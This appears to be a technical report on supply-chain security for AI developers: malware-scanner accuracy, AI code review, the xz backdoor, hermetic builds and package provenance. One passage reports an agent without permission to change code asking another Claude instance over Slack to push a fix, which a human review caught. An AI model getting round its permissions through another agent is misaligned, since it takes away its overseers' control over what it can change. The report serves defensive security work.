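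Tools for detecting malicious packages vary widely in accuracy. Guo and colleagues ran them on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 benign npm packages and measured precision (the share of flagged packages that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious packages that the tool flags). The best tool, an AI reviewer called IntelGuard, scored 96% on F1, which combines the two. The rule-based GuardDog scored 93%. Among the rest, precision ranged from 50 to 99.9% and recall from 44 to 98.7%.

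An AI reviewer that does well on one test may do poorly on another. The *MOLOT System Card* (2026) reports that SocketAI, a research tool developed in collaboration with Socket, originally achieved 99% precision and 97% F1 on 5,115 npm packages. Guo and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description, gave it the same language model as IntelGuard, and found that its recall was 49 points lower than IntelGuard's. They attribute the gap to IntelGuard first looking up known malware for comparison, while SocketAI's model assesses only the code. A company that only asks a good model whether a package is safe may therefore miss a lot of malware.

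Classifiers also go out of date. One classifier's score fell from 87% to 39% between 2021 and 2023 because attackers had begun writing short, plain malware that looks like ordinary code. Tools that analyze only code could not detect about 21% of the malware, since an attack can be in a package's settings file instead.

### False alarms

Nearly half the packages in that benchmark were malicious, but almost none of the packages a company receives are, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) cites earlier work in which PyPI scanners wrongly flagged 15 to 30% of legitimate packages and analysts had to review over 4,000 false alerts a week.

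Newer tools do much better. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a tool that scanned 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over about five weeks and flagged 144, of which 113 were malicious. Most of the 31 false alarms were harmless test demos. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports a 37-day trial in which a different tool examined 91,949 PyPI packages and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, with two false alarms a day. The same tool monitored 1,596 packages at a large software company on a much more sensitive setting and raised only 1.24 false alarms a day. None of these figures includes malware the tools missed, because nobody knew how much there was.

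In a test, the AI agents in *CHASE* (2026) caught 98.4% of the malicious PyPI packages and wrongly flagged 0.08% of the harmless ones, taking a median of 4.5 minutes per package. The table shows how the false alarm rate would affect the workload of a company that receives 1,000 harmless package versions a week and spends 15 minutes on each false alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per week | Time spent on them |
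|---|---|---|
| 0.08% (CHASE) | about 1 | 12 minutes |
| 0.1% (the PyPI setting in *One Detector Fits All*) | 1 | 15 minutes |
| 15% (low end for older scanners) | 150 | 37.5 hours |
| 30% (high end for older scanners) | 300 | 75 hours |

At 15%, the scanner would create several times more work than Edher's manual reviews did. People in that position tend to loosen the scanner's settings or switch it off.

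Some malware goes undetected for years. CHASE mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. A release-age delay would not have stopped it. Drawing on earlier comparisons, *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) notes that AI reviewers can give different answers to the same question. A malicious package that fails one scan might therefore pass the next, so a company should keep the first verdict rather than let people resubmit a package repeatedly until it passes.

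### AI-written code and AI reviewers

Human reviewers are also short of time because their colleagues produce far more code with AI's help. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's model Claude writes about 80% of the company's merged code. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and Clinton recalls that human review soon limited how fast the company could move.

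Anthropic has AI agents do much of the reviewing. Several agents examine each proposed change, each with a narrow task and a separate context so that one agent's mistake doesn't mislead the others. Conventional code scanners also run. The company sorts its code by risk, and some codebases still need a person's approval for every change. In the others, agents can approve changes, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments that a person has to approve, while the security team tries to get malicious changes past it.

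The share of changes that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Clinton links the rise to a rule that agents must write a proof of each problem they report. Clinton also estimates that the current checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents at claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. Both numbers are encouraging for ordinary bugs, but neither measures how many of the security team's planted changes got through, which would better indicate how these agents would handle a hostile package.

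Separate agents are not always independent. After a model upgrade, an agent that could investigate incidents but not change code asked another Claude instance over Slack to push a fix. A human review caught the attempt. Clinton concluded that access to other agents should count as part of an agent's permissions.

All this concerns Anthropic's own code, but it affects outside code too. An AI agent can add a dependency in one line, and a reviewer who approves that line also lets in every package that dependency pulls in. Clinton's list of threats that the company designs against includes poisoned dependencies that an agent treats as trusted input. Any change to a lockfile, however small, should therefore start the package review described above, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

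### What a reviewer would have seen in xz

Enck identifies the two main parts of the xz backdoor as a binary test file and a build file called build-to-host.m4. The test file was in the project's public repository, but the harmful version of build-to-host.m4 was only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that Linux distributions download and build. Someone who read only the repository would have seen the payload but not the code that unpacked it.

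| Place | What was there | What a careful reviewer could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Program source, in the repository | Compression code, with a feature called ifunc that picks between versions of a function at start-up | Very little, since ifunc has honest uses |
| Test folder, in the repository | Compressed sample files with the payload hidden inside | Binary files that came with no way to recreate them |
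| Build settings, in the repository | A stray period that made a check for Landlock, a Linux sandboxing feature, always fail | The period, by reading that change character by character |
| Release archive | A build-to-host.m4 that unpacked the payload during the build | A file missing from the repository and different from the standard version |

None of these clues was conclusive. Developers need damaged files to test how a compression tool handles them. Release archives of that kind usually contain generated files that aren't in the repository, and GNU's shared library code includes a genuine build-to-host.m4, so the reviewer would have had to compare the two copies. In mid-2023 the attacker also got ifunc turned off when OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding service, built xz, which made the service less likely to find the backdoor later.

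xz would have passed a license check, and it would have passed most fitness checks because it was widely used and had an active maintainer. That maintainer planted a backdoor, which Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found while investigating why SSH logins had become about half a second slower.

The case shows a gap in the quick audits. ChromeOS never runs a crate's tests, so it tells auditors they can ignore them, and Chromium's checklist exempts tests too. But the xz build read its payload from the test folder whether or not anyone ran a test. Leaving tests unreviewed is safe only if the company deletes them before it builds. Chromium's rule about inspecting code that runs during the build would at least have led a reviewer to the altered file. Google's import rules would have given more protection, because an engineer who follows them takes the source from GitHub and replaces the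 build scripts, and so never receives the altered file or runs anything that unpacks the payload.

### Why updates get less scrutiny

The attacks on xz, LiteLLM and Axios all arrived as updates to packages that many companies already trusted, so even a perfect review at first import would not have caught them. Google and Chromium still put most of their review effort into the first import. They tell engineers that they can normally modify the code afterwards as much as they want without another third-party approval. An upgrade at Google changes METADATA, which records the new version, so the system may still assign a third-party reviewer. Google tells these reviewers to comment "no compliance implications" and leave the approval to others.

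The main reason is the volume of updates. At one point in 2026, the latest 100 changes Chromium listed for its Rust directory covered about eight weeks, and roughly 70 were version updates. According to Chromium, an engineer on a weekly rotation runs a script that prepares a separate change for each update, and one of the directory's owners has to approve the result. New major versions also go to the crate's owner, because a crate's behavior can change without failing any test. During those weeks, Chromium also began requiring these updates to be at least 14 days old, twice the usual delay, which gives outsiders time to notice problems its reviewers miss.

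Reviewers also save time by reading only what changed. This works well for spotting an added credential stealer but less well for subtle flaws, because a harmless-looking edit in one file can break an assumption that unchanged code elsewhere depends on. Chromium's *unsafe Rust Guidelines* acknowledges this risk for unsafe blocks but calls it unrealistic to re-audit all of them at every update. Security fixes also create pressure to review quickly, since a slow review leaves a known flaw open.

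An AI developer can't read every update to PyTorch's dependencies, let alone vLLM's, but a program can compare each new version with the last and hold back those with changes that attackers need. The malicious release of Axios added a dependency, LiteLLM 1.82.8 added a .pth file that runs whenever Python starts, and xz added unexplained binaries and altered a build file. Most bug fixes do none of these things, so a person could review the updates that are held back. This check would have missed LiteLLM 1.82.7, which had its data-stealing code in an ordinary module. A scanner or a reviewer would have to read the changed code to catch it.

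## Building software only from declared inputs

Even carefully reviewed source code can produce different programs on different machines, because the compiler, the system's libraries and any stray file the build finds can all change the result. A hermetic build prevents this by using only the inputs that developers have declared. *Hermeticity*, a page in the manual for the Bazel build system, describes the aim as always getting the same output from the same source and settings, whatever software is installed on the host machine.

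A build with fixed inputs can still produce slightly different files each time, for instance because a tool writes the current time into its output. Reproducible builds, which produce identical files, need both fixed inputs and extra work to remove such differences. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found that 53 to 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, depending on the registry, and they list unpinned build tools among the main causes of mismatches.

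### What an ordinary build picks up

Suppose fastgrid, the made-up package from earlier examples, contains C code, and an engineer compiles it on a workstation with the usual command. Everything in the table can affect the finished program, but none of it appears in the project's lockfile.

| What the build picks up | Example | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Tools on the host | The first C compiler the build finds | Two machines produce different programs |
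| System libraries and headers | An old library in a system folder | The program contains a flaw that the project's own version has fixed |
| Environment variables | Compiler options that someone set in a login script years ago | The program behaves differently for one person |
| Files in the home directory | A package manager's cache | The build uses an outdated or altered package |
| Downloads during the build | A script that fetches a data file | Whoever controls the file can change the program |

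Language-specific tools leave some of these gaps even when they pin versions. Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vibenix* that a Rust package can include a build script, build.rs, and that Rust's lockfile doesn't cover what this script runs.

### How Bazel enforces the list

Bazel divides a build into actions. Each action is one command, such as compiling a single file, with a list of the files it reads and the files it writes. The build then goes roughly like this:

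1. Bazel reads the project's BUILD files, in which developers declare what each part depends on, and works out a graph of all the actions.
2. It downloads outside code and compares each file with a hash in the project's settings.
3. It picks a toolchain, meaning the compiler and related tools. In a hermetic setup, Bazel downloads these as well and treats them as inputs like any source file.
4. For each action, it computes a cache key from the command, the environment variables and the contents of the declared inputs. If a colleague has already run an action with the same key, Bazel can reuse the result from a shared cache.
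5. Otherwise, it creates a fresh directory, places only the declared inputs there, runs the command and keeps only the declared outputs. This is the sandbox.

The graph in step 1 can be wrong without anyone noticing. In an example from Bazel's manual, package `a` declares that it needs `b`, and `b` needs `c`. Somebody then makes `a` use `c` directly but forgets to declare it. The build keeps working because `b` still brings in `c`, but `a` breaks when the developers of `b` stop using `c`.

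The hashes in step 2 protect a download's contents but not its availability. Google's deterministic build for one of its machine-learning services still relies on GitHub, PyPI and Docker Hub, according to Google's *On-Device Personalization federated compute deterministic build*. An internal mirror solves the availability problem.

Step 2 also has a security gap, because the rules that fetch outside code can run any program outside the sandbox. Tweag's *How to keep a Bazel project hermetic?* (2022) explains that a rule that installs Python or npm packages may compile parts of them with whatever compiler and system libraries it finds. A malicious install script could run at the same point, before any sandbox exists. Teams can avoid much of this by fetching only prebuilt wheels and turning off npm's install scripts.

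### An undeclared header

In this made-up example, a research team has a small C program, `grade.c`, that counts how many of a model's answers pass. It gets the pass mark from a header, a file of shared definitions:

```
#include "grading.h"     // defines PASS_MARK
...
if (score >= PASS_MARK) passed++;
```

A setup script once wrote `grading.h` into everybody's copy of the source folder, with a pass mark of 0.5. One researcher changed it to 0.6 for an experiment and forgot. The BUILD file doesn't mention the header:

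```
genrule(
    name = "build_grade",
    srcs = ["grade.c"],
    outs = ["grade"],
    cmd = "cc $(location grade.c) -o $@",
)
```

Suppose a model's answers score 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70.

| Kind of build | Most machines | The researcher's workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Without a sandbox | 2 of 3 pass | 1 of 3 passes |
| With the sandbox | Build fails | Build fails |
| With the sandbox, after the team adds `grading.h` to the repository and to `srcs` | 2 of 3 pass | 2 of 3 pass |

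Without a sandbox, the compiler finds `grading.h` next to `grade.c` and succeeds, so nobody has reason to suspect a problem. In a sandbox that contains only `grade.c`, the compiler stops with "grading.h: No such file or directory". *2.3.2 Sandboxing*, part of a Bazel guide by the software consultancy VirtusLab, reproduces a similar failure with a text file in Bazel 9.

A shared cache can spread the error from an unsandboxed build to other machines. The cache key covers `grade.c` and the command, but not the undeclared header, so the key is the same on every machine. If the researcher builds first and uploads the result, colleagues receive the program with a pass mark of 0.6. The key also doesn't record whether the action ran in a sandbox, so turning on the sandbox doesn't remove that result, and the team has to clear the cache.

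One of Tweag's clients had this problem on a shared build machine. One build left a generated header behind, and another build found it before the correct header of the same name. The failure was hard to reproduce.

### Where Bazel's defaults are weak

The sandbox would not have caught the header if it had been in a system folder such as `/usr/include`. According to Bazel's manual, sandboxed programs can still read any file on the machine by its full path. The example's `cc` is also an undeclared input, because it is whatever compiler the host has.

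Network access is also open by default, so an action can download something and still succeed. VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings* recommends turning it off, along with a fixed set of environment variables, which became the default only in Bazel 9. Together with a setting that requires the Linux sandbox, the configuration looks like this:

```
build --incompatible_strict_action_env
build --sandbox_default_allow_network=false
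build --spawn_strategy=linux-sandbox
```

The last line makes Bazel stop with an error if its Linux sandbox can't run, which is usually the case inside an ordinary Docker container. By default, Bazel switches to a weaker sandbox without warning. A company that builds in containers can give the container extra privileges, which weakens the barrier around the whole build, or use remote execution, in which Bazel sends each action and its declared files to a separate machine. Bazel's sandbox on Macs is also weaker and leaves the host's files readable, according to VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*.

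In *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems*, Zheng, Adams and Hassan (2024) built 70 open-source Bazel projects, recorded 150 million file operations and checked whether each file came from Bazel or from the host. None of the projects was fully hermetic. The median project used 21 libraries and 9 tools from the host, and most of the tools it used directly were ordinary utilities such as tar and grep. A few builds read pip, yarn or Cargo package caches.

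Whether projects used the host's tools depended largely on the defaults. Bazel's rules for Go download their own tools, and only 1 of the 24 projects that used them switched to the host's. The Python rules used the host's Python by default, and only 1 of 13 projects changed that. An AI developer should therefore set hermetic defaults for the whole company, since few teams will do it themselves. The C and C++ rules need particular attention because they still look for a compiler on the host in Bazel 9.

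### Nix and Buck2

Nix, a package manager, is stricter. As Monis and colleagues describe it, each package has a recipe that declares its source, tools and dependencies, and Nix builds the package in an environment that contains practically nothing else. A header in the host's `/usr/include` therefore wouldn't be visible. The build has no network access, and Nix downloads a file only if the recipe gives its hash.

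Nix stores each result in a folder whose name includes a hash of everything that went into it:

```
/nix/store/7d1e...-fastgrid-2.1.0
```

If somebody updates the compiler, the hash changes, and fastgrid and every package that depends on it get new folders. The old version stays where it was, so two projects can use different versions on one machine. However, programs that expect tools in the usual places break. A program that calls `/usr/bin/git` may build without errors but fail when run, until a packager patches the path.

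Meta's Buck2 is closer to Bazel. Developers declare dependencies in similar files, and Buck2 works out a graph of actions and caches their results. The main difference for hermeticity is that Buck2 enforces the declarations only when actions run remotely. Meta designed it around remote execution, where an undeclared header causes an error because the remote machine never received it. Actions that run on the developer's own machine have no sandbox, so the same mistake can pass unnoticed. A company that adopts Buck2 without a remote execution service therefore gets much less protection than Meta does.

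### Python and CUDA as build inputs

JAX and TensorFlow are Google's machine learning libraries, and XLA is the compiler JAX relies on. All three build with Bazel, and Google has gradually moved their largest host dependencies into the builds' declared inputs.

| Component | Where the build gets it |
|---|---|
| Python itself | Bazel downloads it |
| Python packages | A lockfile for each Python version |
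| C++ compiler | Bazel downloads it, by default for JAX on ordinary Linux servers |
| CUDA, cuDNN and NCCL (NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs) | Bazel downloads chosen versions from NVIDIA |
| GPU driver and firmware | The machine that runs the program |

JAX's *Building from source* advises thinking about which files a build depends on instead of which programs to install. The system's own Python only runs a helper script that starts the build. The script picks the Python version that matches the system's unless the engineer names another, so the host still has some influence. TensorFlow keeps a separate lockfile for each Python version too. JAX's *Add Hermetic C++ Toolchains for Linux x86_64 builds* made a downloaded compiler the default, with a flag for engineers who want to use their own.

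Builds used to use whatever copy of CUDA the engineer had installed. OpenXLA's *Hermetic CUDA overview* now calls that method deprecated. A newer guide, *Hermetic CUDA, CUDNN, NCCL and NVSHMEM overview*, restricts local copies to people who develop NVIDIA's own binaries. Flamefire wrote in *Clarification for hermetic vs local CUDA installations* that they wanted to use the CUDA version already on a cluster but couldn't tell which settings would stop Bazel from downloading another.

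JAX's build has several options that bring undeclared or loosely controlled files back in:

- A setting can point the build to CUDA files on the local machine, and another can replace XLA with a local copy.
- By default, the build looks for wheels in a folder called `dist` and offers any suitable ones as dependencies, so a forgotten wheel can get in.
- The update command for nightly packages writes a lockfile without hashes and also searches a second package index. That is the same arrangement that let the malicious torchtriton package in.

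These are useful for development, but a company should block them in release builds.

Some components can't be build inputs. NVIDIA's *Why CUDA Compatibility* explains that a GPU driver has one part that runs like an ordinary library and another that runs inside the operating system's kernel. Bazel can download the library part if an engineer turns on a compatibility option, but the kernel part always comes from the machine. A company can still control the kernel part separately. For example, Google's *COS GPU Driver Compilation Tool* compiles it for one exact version of Google's server operating system. The company can then put that driver in its standard machine image, and pin the firmware of GPUs and network cards the same way.

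Closed libraries such as cuDNN are declared inputs with a fixed version, but nobody outside NVIDIA can inspect how they were built. Google's published JAX wheels leave out the CUDA libraries, so JAX may run with a different CUDA version from the one it was built with. The lockfile for the training environment has to pin those libraries separately.

### Code compiled while a job runs

A lot of GPU code is compiled while a job runs, after the build has finished. With Triton, the GPU compiler that comes with PyTorch, a researcher writes a kernel (a small program for the GPU) as a Python function. Triton compiles it when the training job first calls it, for the GPU and data types in use. `torch.compile`, a PyTorch feature, follows the researcher's Python code as it runs, generates kernels from it and compiles them. JAX also compiles functions when they are first called, using the XLA compiler.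 Google describes JAX and XLA as having a "compiler-first design".

A build system can fix the version of Triton but can't determine in advance what Triton will compile, because that can depend on the size of the data or on settings the researcher changes. The compilation also happens outside any build sandbox, with the training job's permissions, so it can be affected by undeclared inputs that a hermetic build would exclude. For code that runs on the CPU, `torch.compile` uses a C++ compiler on the machine, and environment variables can change the compiler's options. These tools can also time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, so two identical machines may run different code.

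Caches of compiled kernels are the larger security problem. Triton and PyTorch keep these caches on disk, and teams may share them between machines to save time. Anyone who can write to a shared cache could plant code that runs in other people's jobs.

For production services, a company can compile models ahead of time with PyTorch's AOTInductor and deploy the result like any other program. Research code changes too often for that, so a research cluster can instead use a fixed image with a known compiler. Each job can have its own cache, or jobs can share one that only a trusted job can write to.

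### What hermetic builds cost

Making builds hermetic takes a lot of work, even for a company that already uses Bazel. The change *Introduce hermetic CUDA in Google ML projects* touched 127 files and added 5,095 lines. Hermetic builds also need upkeep. In January 2026, Bazel completely removed WORKSPACE, its old system for declaring outside dependencies, five years after introducing the replacement (Bazel, 2026). JAX's build instructions still tell people to edit WORKSPACE files, so anyone who has followed them must convert those files before moving to Bazel 9.

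Sandboxing rarely slows Linux builds by more than a few percent. The slowdown is greater on Macs and for actions with very many input files. Long dependency lists can slow builds much more than the sandbox does. According to VirtusLab's *3.4.5 Managing unused_deps*, engineers at the payments company Stripe spent a combined 150 hours a day waiting for Bazel. One new service declared 1,400 Java libraries, and the team suspected that people had copied dependencies until the code compiled. Bazel can't detect which declared dependencies are unnecessary, so it rebuilds the service whenever any of them changes.

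Some projects have left Bazel because maintaining it cost more than they expected, according to research by Alfadel and McIntosh cited by Monis and colleagues. Nix also has a reputation for being difficult. In a 2024 community survey, people who didn't regularly use it complained about confusing documentation and the language they had to write build recipes in.

An AI developer can limit the work involved by using hermetic builds only for the shared base environment and the code it considers worth vendoring. Most researchers can then work on top of that base without running the build themselves, just as JAX's developers recommend a prebuilt wheel to people who change only JAX's Python code.

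### AI agents that write Nix packages

Vibenix is an AI agent that writes Nix recipes. It starts from a template, runs the build, reads the error log, edits the recipe and tries again. Monis and colleagues tested it on packages added to Nix's public collection after the models' training data ended.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| New packages that built (of 466) | 95.3% | 89.3% |
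| Average cost per package | $0.14 | $0.02 |
| Packages that worked when people checked them (sample of 100) | 47% | 51% |
| The same, after a refinement step | 82% | 76% |
| Updates to existing packages that built (of 267) | 87.6% | 87.6% |

Most of the difference came from the repeated attempts. An older tool that asks the model for a recipe only once got at most 5.6% of packages to build.

About half of the recipes that built successfully still produced software that didn't work properly. In the refinement step, the model runs the package in a virtual machine, criticizes the recipe and improves it. This more than doubled the time and cost but fixed many of the faulty packages. Automated tests showed almost no improvement, perhaps because some faulty recipes skipped the tests that should have caught them. A company that uses such an agent should therefore have somebody run the finished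 package, at least for shared libraries.

Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones may do better. But the test excluded the hardest cases, including packages that take over 15 minutes to build, need changes to their source code or have restrictive licenses. That rules out most CUDA software, so the results are weak evidence of how well models can package PyTorch or vLLM.

The agent also doesn't judge whether the source is safe. It gives Nix a dummy hash, then copies the real one from the resulting error message into the recipe, as human packagers do. This pins whatever the server sent that day, so the source should come from an internal mirror that has already scanned it and applied the release-age delay.

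### Malicious source

If the source code is malicious, a hermetic build still produces malicious software. A hermetic build of xz, for example, would have taken the compromised release archive as a declared input, confirmed its hash and produced the same backdoored library every time.

Hermetic builds block attacks that need undeclared inputs. For instance, the download of the Axios backdoor would fail inside a sandbox with no network access, but it could still succeed if the package's install script ran while Bazel was fetching dependencies.

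Bazel's default sandbox also does little to stop credential theft. A hostile build script can read SSH keys from their usual location and send them over the network. Blocking network access closes that route, but the sandbox still isn't a complete barrier. *Linux sandboxes do not isolate "abstract" UNIX domain sockets (IPC)* (2025), a Bazel user's bug report, describes compilers accidentally communicating between sandboxes. Builds of outside code should therefore run on machines that hold no valuable credentials.

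After an attack, a security team can search the dependency graph much as it would search lockfiles. The graph also includes compilers and system libraries that an ordinary build would take from the host.

### Testing a claim of hermeticity

An assessor should first ask which builds the claim covers and where the known exceptions are. Google's kernel build for Android has a public list of them, in Android's *Ensuring Hermeticity*. Since Zheng and colleagues found leaks in all 70 projects they tested, a company that reports no exceptions has probably not looked very hard. The following tests can find them:

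- **Build offline with empty caches.** The assessor downloads the declared inputs, disconnects the network, clears every local and shared cache of build results, and builds. The caches matter because Bazel can reuse a result from before the company blocked network access.
- **Build in a bare container.** It should hold only the source code and the host tools that the project admits to needing. Anything else the build relies on will cause an error.
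- **Plant a trap.** In a disposable container, the assessor replaces the system's C compiler with a script that prints a warning and stops. A build that uses only its own compiler will finish normally. A changed header in a system folder tests for another common leak.
- **Compare two machines.** Bazel can log the inputs and outputs of every action. If the inputs differ between a laptop and a build server, something on the host has leaked in. If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the likely cause is a timestamp or some other random element in a tool.
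- **Trace the files.** Zheng and colleagues used strace, a standard Linux tool, to record every file that a build opened. This finds host files that a successful build would otherwise hide, but it needs a separate check for network access.

For machine-learning software, the assessor should also search the build settings for local CUDA paths and lockfiles without hashes. Bazel's `--subcommands` option prints the commands it runs, and *rules ml toolchain* explains that this makes it possible to check that the compiler doesn't come from the host. The assessor can also start a typical training job with an empty kernel cache and record which compilers it launches. Any code those compilers produce falls outside the company's claim, however strict the original build was.

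## Checking that a package matches its source

A hermetic build controls what goes into software that a company builds itself, but most packages on PyPI and npm were built by somebody else. Maintainers build the files on their own machines or on a service such as GitHub Actions, then upload them. As Solarin and colleagues point out, the registry has no authoritative record of how the files were built. The Linux distribution Debian avoids this problem by building its packages on its own servers from signed source.

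Reading a project's repository reveals little about the file that pip installs. An attacker can tamper with the build, or steal an upload token and publish a file the project never built, and in both cases the repository may stay clean. Legitimate files also differ from the repository, because build tools rewrite settings files, leave out tests and generate new code. The xz attacker hid a harmful build file among these differences.

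A company can check that a file was built from a given source by rebuilding that source and comparing the result with the file, or by verifying a signed statement from the service that built the file.

### Rebuilding and comparing

To check the wheel of fastgrid 2.1.0, the made-up package from earlier examples, somebody would have to:

1. Find the project's repository and the exact commit behind version 2.1.0.
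2. Set up the same versions of Python, the compiler and the build tools.
3. Build the wheel.
4. Compute the hashes of the new wheel and the one on PyPI, and compare them.

If the hashes match, nobody slipped anything into the wheel during the original build or the upload, unless the same attacker also got into the second build. Malicious source would still pass. If the hashes differ, the reason may be harmless, since one changed byte produces a completely different hash and builds vary in many innocent ways:

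- A wheel is a zip archive, which stores a modification time for each file.
- Operating systems don't always list a folder's files in the same order, so the order inside the archive can change.
- Some tools write the path of the build folder into their output.
- Two versions of a compiler can turn the same source into different machine code.

To prevent differences caused by file order, build paths and timestamps, developers can sort the files, build in a standard folder and give every tool the same fixed time, which many tools read from the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable. Differences caused by tool versions are harder to prevent, because many projects don't record which versions they used.

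Solarin and colleagues examined 134 mismatched packages and identified 185 causes. Different versions of build tools or dependencies accounted for 47. For example, the maintainers of tidesurf built it with version 3.2.3 of Cython, which translates Python-like code into C, while the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different C files. In 38 cases the project's release workflow had edited the source before building, and in 28 it had generated files that an ordinary build doesn't produce. Timestamps accounted for only 18, and differing folders for 14.

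When Solarin and colleagues built each package twice in their own environment, the two results were identical for 93 to 100% of packages, depending on the registry. So the main obstacle is finding out how the maintainers built the published package. Rerunning the maintainers' release workflows improved the result for only five of the 210 Rust and npm packages in a trial.

### Ignoring harmless differences

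A weaker standard is functional equivalence, which accepts two files that differ but should behave the same. No program can decide this for all software, so checkers settle for a list of differences they consider harmless. Solarin and colleagues accept a match at any of three levels:

| Level | What must match |
|---|---|
| Byte-identical | The whole file |
| Content-identical | Every file inside the archive, but not times, order or permissions |
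| Code-identical | The same, apart from listed differences in metadata and documentation |

The list of ignored differences has to be short and specific. Solarin and colleagues' list includes generated files called `_version.py`. These usually hold just a version number, but Python can run any code in them, so an attacker who knew about the exemption could try to hide code there. Solarin and colleagues acknowledge that a match at this level doesn't prove that every ignored difference is safe.

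Dietrich and White built a stricter checker for Python, daleq4py. It strips comments and formatting from Python files, hashes what remains, and applies written rules to the metadata. One rule ignores which standard build tool made the wheel. Another ignores RECORD, the wheel's list of its own files and their hashes, because any change elsewhere in the wheel changes RECORD too. The checker computes its own hashes, so it would still detect an added file. It also records which rules it applied, so an engineer can examine why it accepted a wheel. The claim that these rules never hide a change in behavior depends on careful human review of the rules.

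### How often rebuilding works

Dietrich and White collected 12,180 releases of 2,447 popular PyPI packages, taking up to five recent releases of each. They left out 1,731 releases with compiled code and rebuilt the remaining 10,449 with two tools, Oracle's Macaron and Google's OSS Rebuild. The work took about 24 days on one Apple computer. The percentages below are shares of all 10,449 releases.

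| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a wheel | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Wheel identical to the one on PyPI | 1,092 (10.5%) | 1,131 (10.8%) |
| Python source confirmed to match the published wheel | 5,960 (57.0%) | 5,541 (53.0%) |
| Of those, equivalent according to daleq4py | 3,588 (34.3%) | 4,374 (41.9%) |

A company that blocked every package whose hash didn't match would block nearly nine in ten of these packages, almost all of which are presumably harmless. With daleq4py, it would still have to investigate or exempt more than half. That is too many to review by hand, although a company could start with a short list of packages it knows it can rebuild.

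Solarin and colleagues tested the latest releases of 34,005 packages on four registries with their own tool, AVP, which uses only public information from the registry and its links. They deliberately included many packages with attestations, which are rare, and reported the rest separately. The table covers only the packages without attestations, and its last column is the product of the previous two.

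| Registry | Rebuild completed | Completed rebuilds that matched at some level | Share of all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| crates.io (Rust) | 74.7% | 87.4% | 65% |
| RubyGems (Ruby) | 70.9% | 79.4% | 56% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | 32% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | 27% |

Rust does well partly because its packages record the commit they came from. The figures for whole registries would be lower, because the study excluded packages that don't link to a public repository. Between 15 and 42% of packages, depending on the registry, had no valid repository address.

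A package's size and popularity had little effect on whether it matched its source, but the build tool mattered a lot. Many Python wheels built with hatchling, a newer tool, matched with little allowance for differences, while wheels built with the old `setup.py` method rarely matched. Compiled packages also matched much less often than pure Python ones, which is a problem for AI developers because they depend on C++ and GPU code.

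Getting any build to finish can be difficult. *Unlocking Reproducibility* (Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues, 2025) extended Macaron to work out build instructions for Java packages from their GitHub workflows. The tool produced instructions for 134 of 200 randomly chosen popular packages, and 40 of those built at the first attempt. Moving some builds to another machine and correcting Java versions got 58 more to build, so 98 of the 200 (49%) built in total. The study didn't compare the results with the published files.

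In an earlier set of packages, the tool failed on 11 that another tool had built. For ten of them, a dependency was no longer available. A company that might need to rebuild a package later should therefore keep the package's dependencies and build tools on the internal mirror too.

### OSS Rebuild and packages used in AI

Google's OSS Rebuild is meant to save users this work. It infers how to build popular packages from PyPI, npm and crates.io, builds them hermetically, compares the results with the published files and issues attestations for its rebuilds. When automation fails, people can help write the build instructions. Solarin and colleagues compared OSS Rebuild with AVP on 600 packages, half of which OSS Rebuild already supported.

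| Sample of 100 packages | Verified by OSS Rebuild | Verified by AVP |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI, supported | 26 | 66 |
| PyPI, unsupported | 25 | 23 |
| npm, supported | 46 | 39 |
| npm, unsupported | 34 | 43 |
| crates.io, supported | 27 | 86 |
| crates.io, unsupported | 0 | 74 |

This comparison comes from AVP's own developers, who used one version of OSS Rebuild and may have missed settings that would have helped it. Still, a company shouldn't assume that OSS Rebuild has verified a package just because Google's list includes it.

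OSS Rebuild is least useful for the packages at the center of AI work. Neither it nor Macaron built the releases with compiled code in Dietrich and White's sample, and the same restriction would rule out PyTorch's wheels. OSS Rebuild could in principle check the pure-Python packages that PyTorch depends on, such as jinja2 and sympy. However, it failed on LiteLLM 1.83.13, which is also pure Python, because it didn't support the project's build tool.

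For PyTorch and vLLM, an AI developer gets more from compiling its own wheels from vendored source than from checking the public wheels against their source. If nobody in the company runs the public wheels, the company's own wheels don't need to match them, but without that comparison the company won't learn whether somebody tampered with the public ones.

### What a provenance attestation records

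A provenance attestation replaces the second build with a signed statement about the first. For fastgrid, the important contents might look like this:

```
file:        fastgrid 2.1.0, Linux wheel
sha256:      7d1e...
repository:  example/fastgrid
commit:      4be0...
workflow:    release.yml
builder:     GitHub Actions
```

To check the statement, a program computes the wheel's hash, compares it with the one in the statement, and verifies the signature. Sigstore, the signing system that PyPI's attestations use, doesn't require the signer to keep a permanent key. The build job proves its identity to Sigstore and receives a certificate that is valid for a few minutes and names the repository and workflow. A public log records the signature so others can look for signatures that shouldn't exist.

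Finally, the program compares the repository and workflow with the ones the company expects. Without this step the check provides little protection, because an attacker can create a repository, build malware there and get a valid attestation for it. The company therefore needs its own list of which repository each package should come from. The company's mirror can do the checking, so the result doesn't depend on each person's installer.

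SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, grades how far a user can trust such statements.

| Build level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the producer built the package, which may be unsigned | Helps find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
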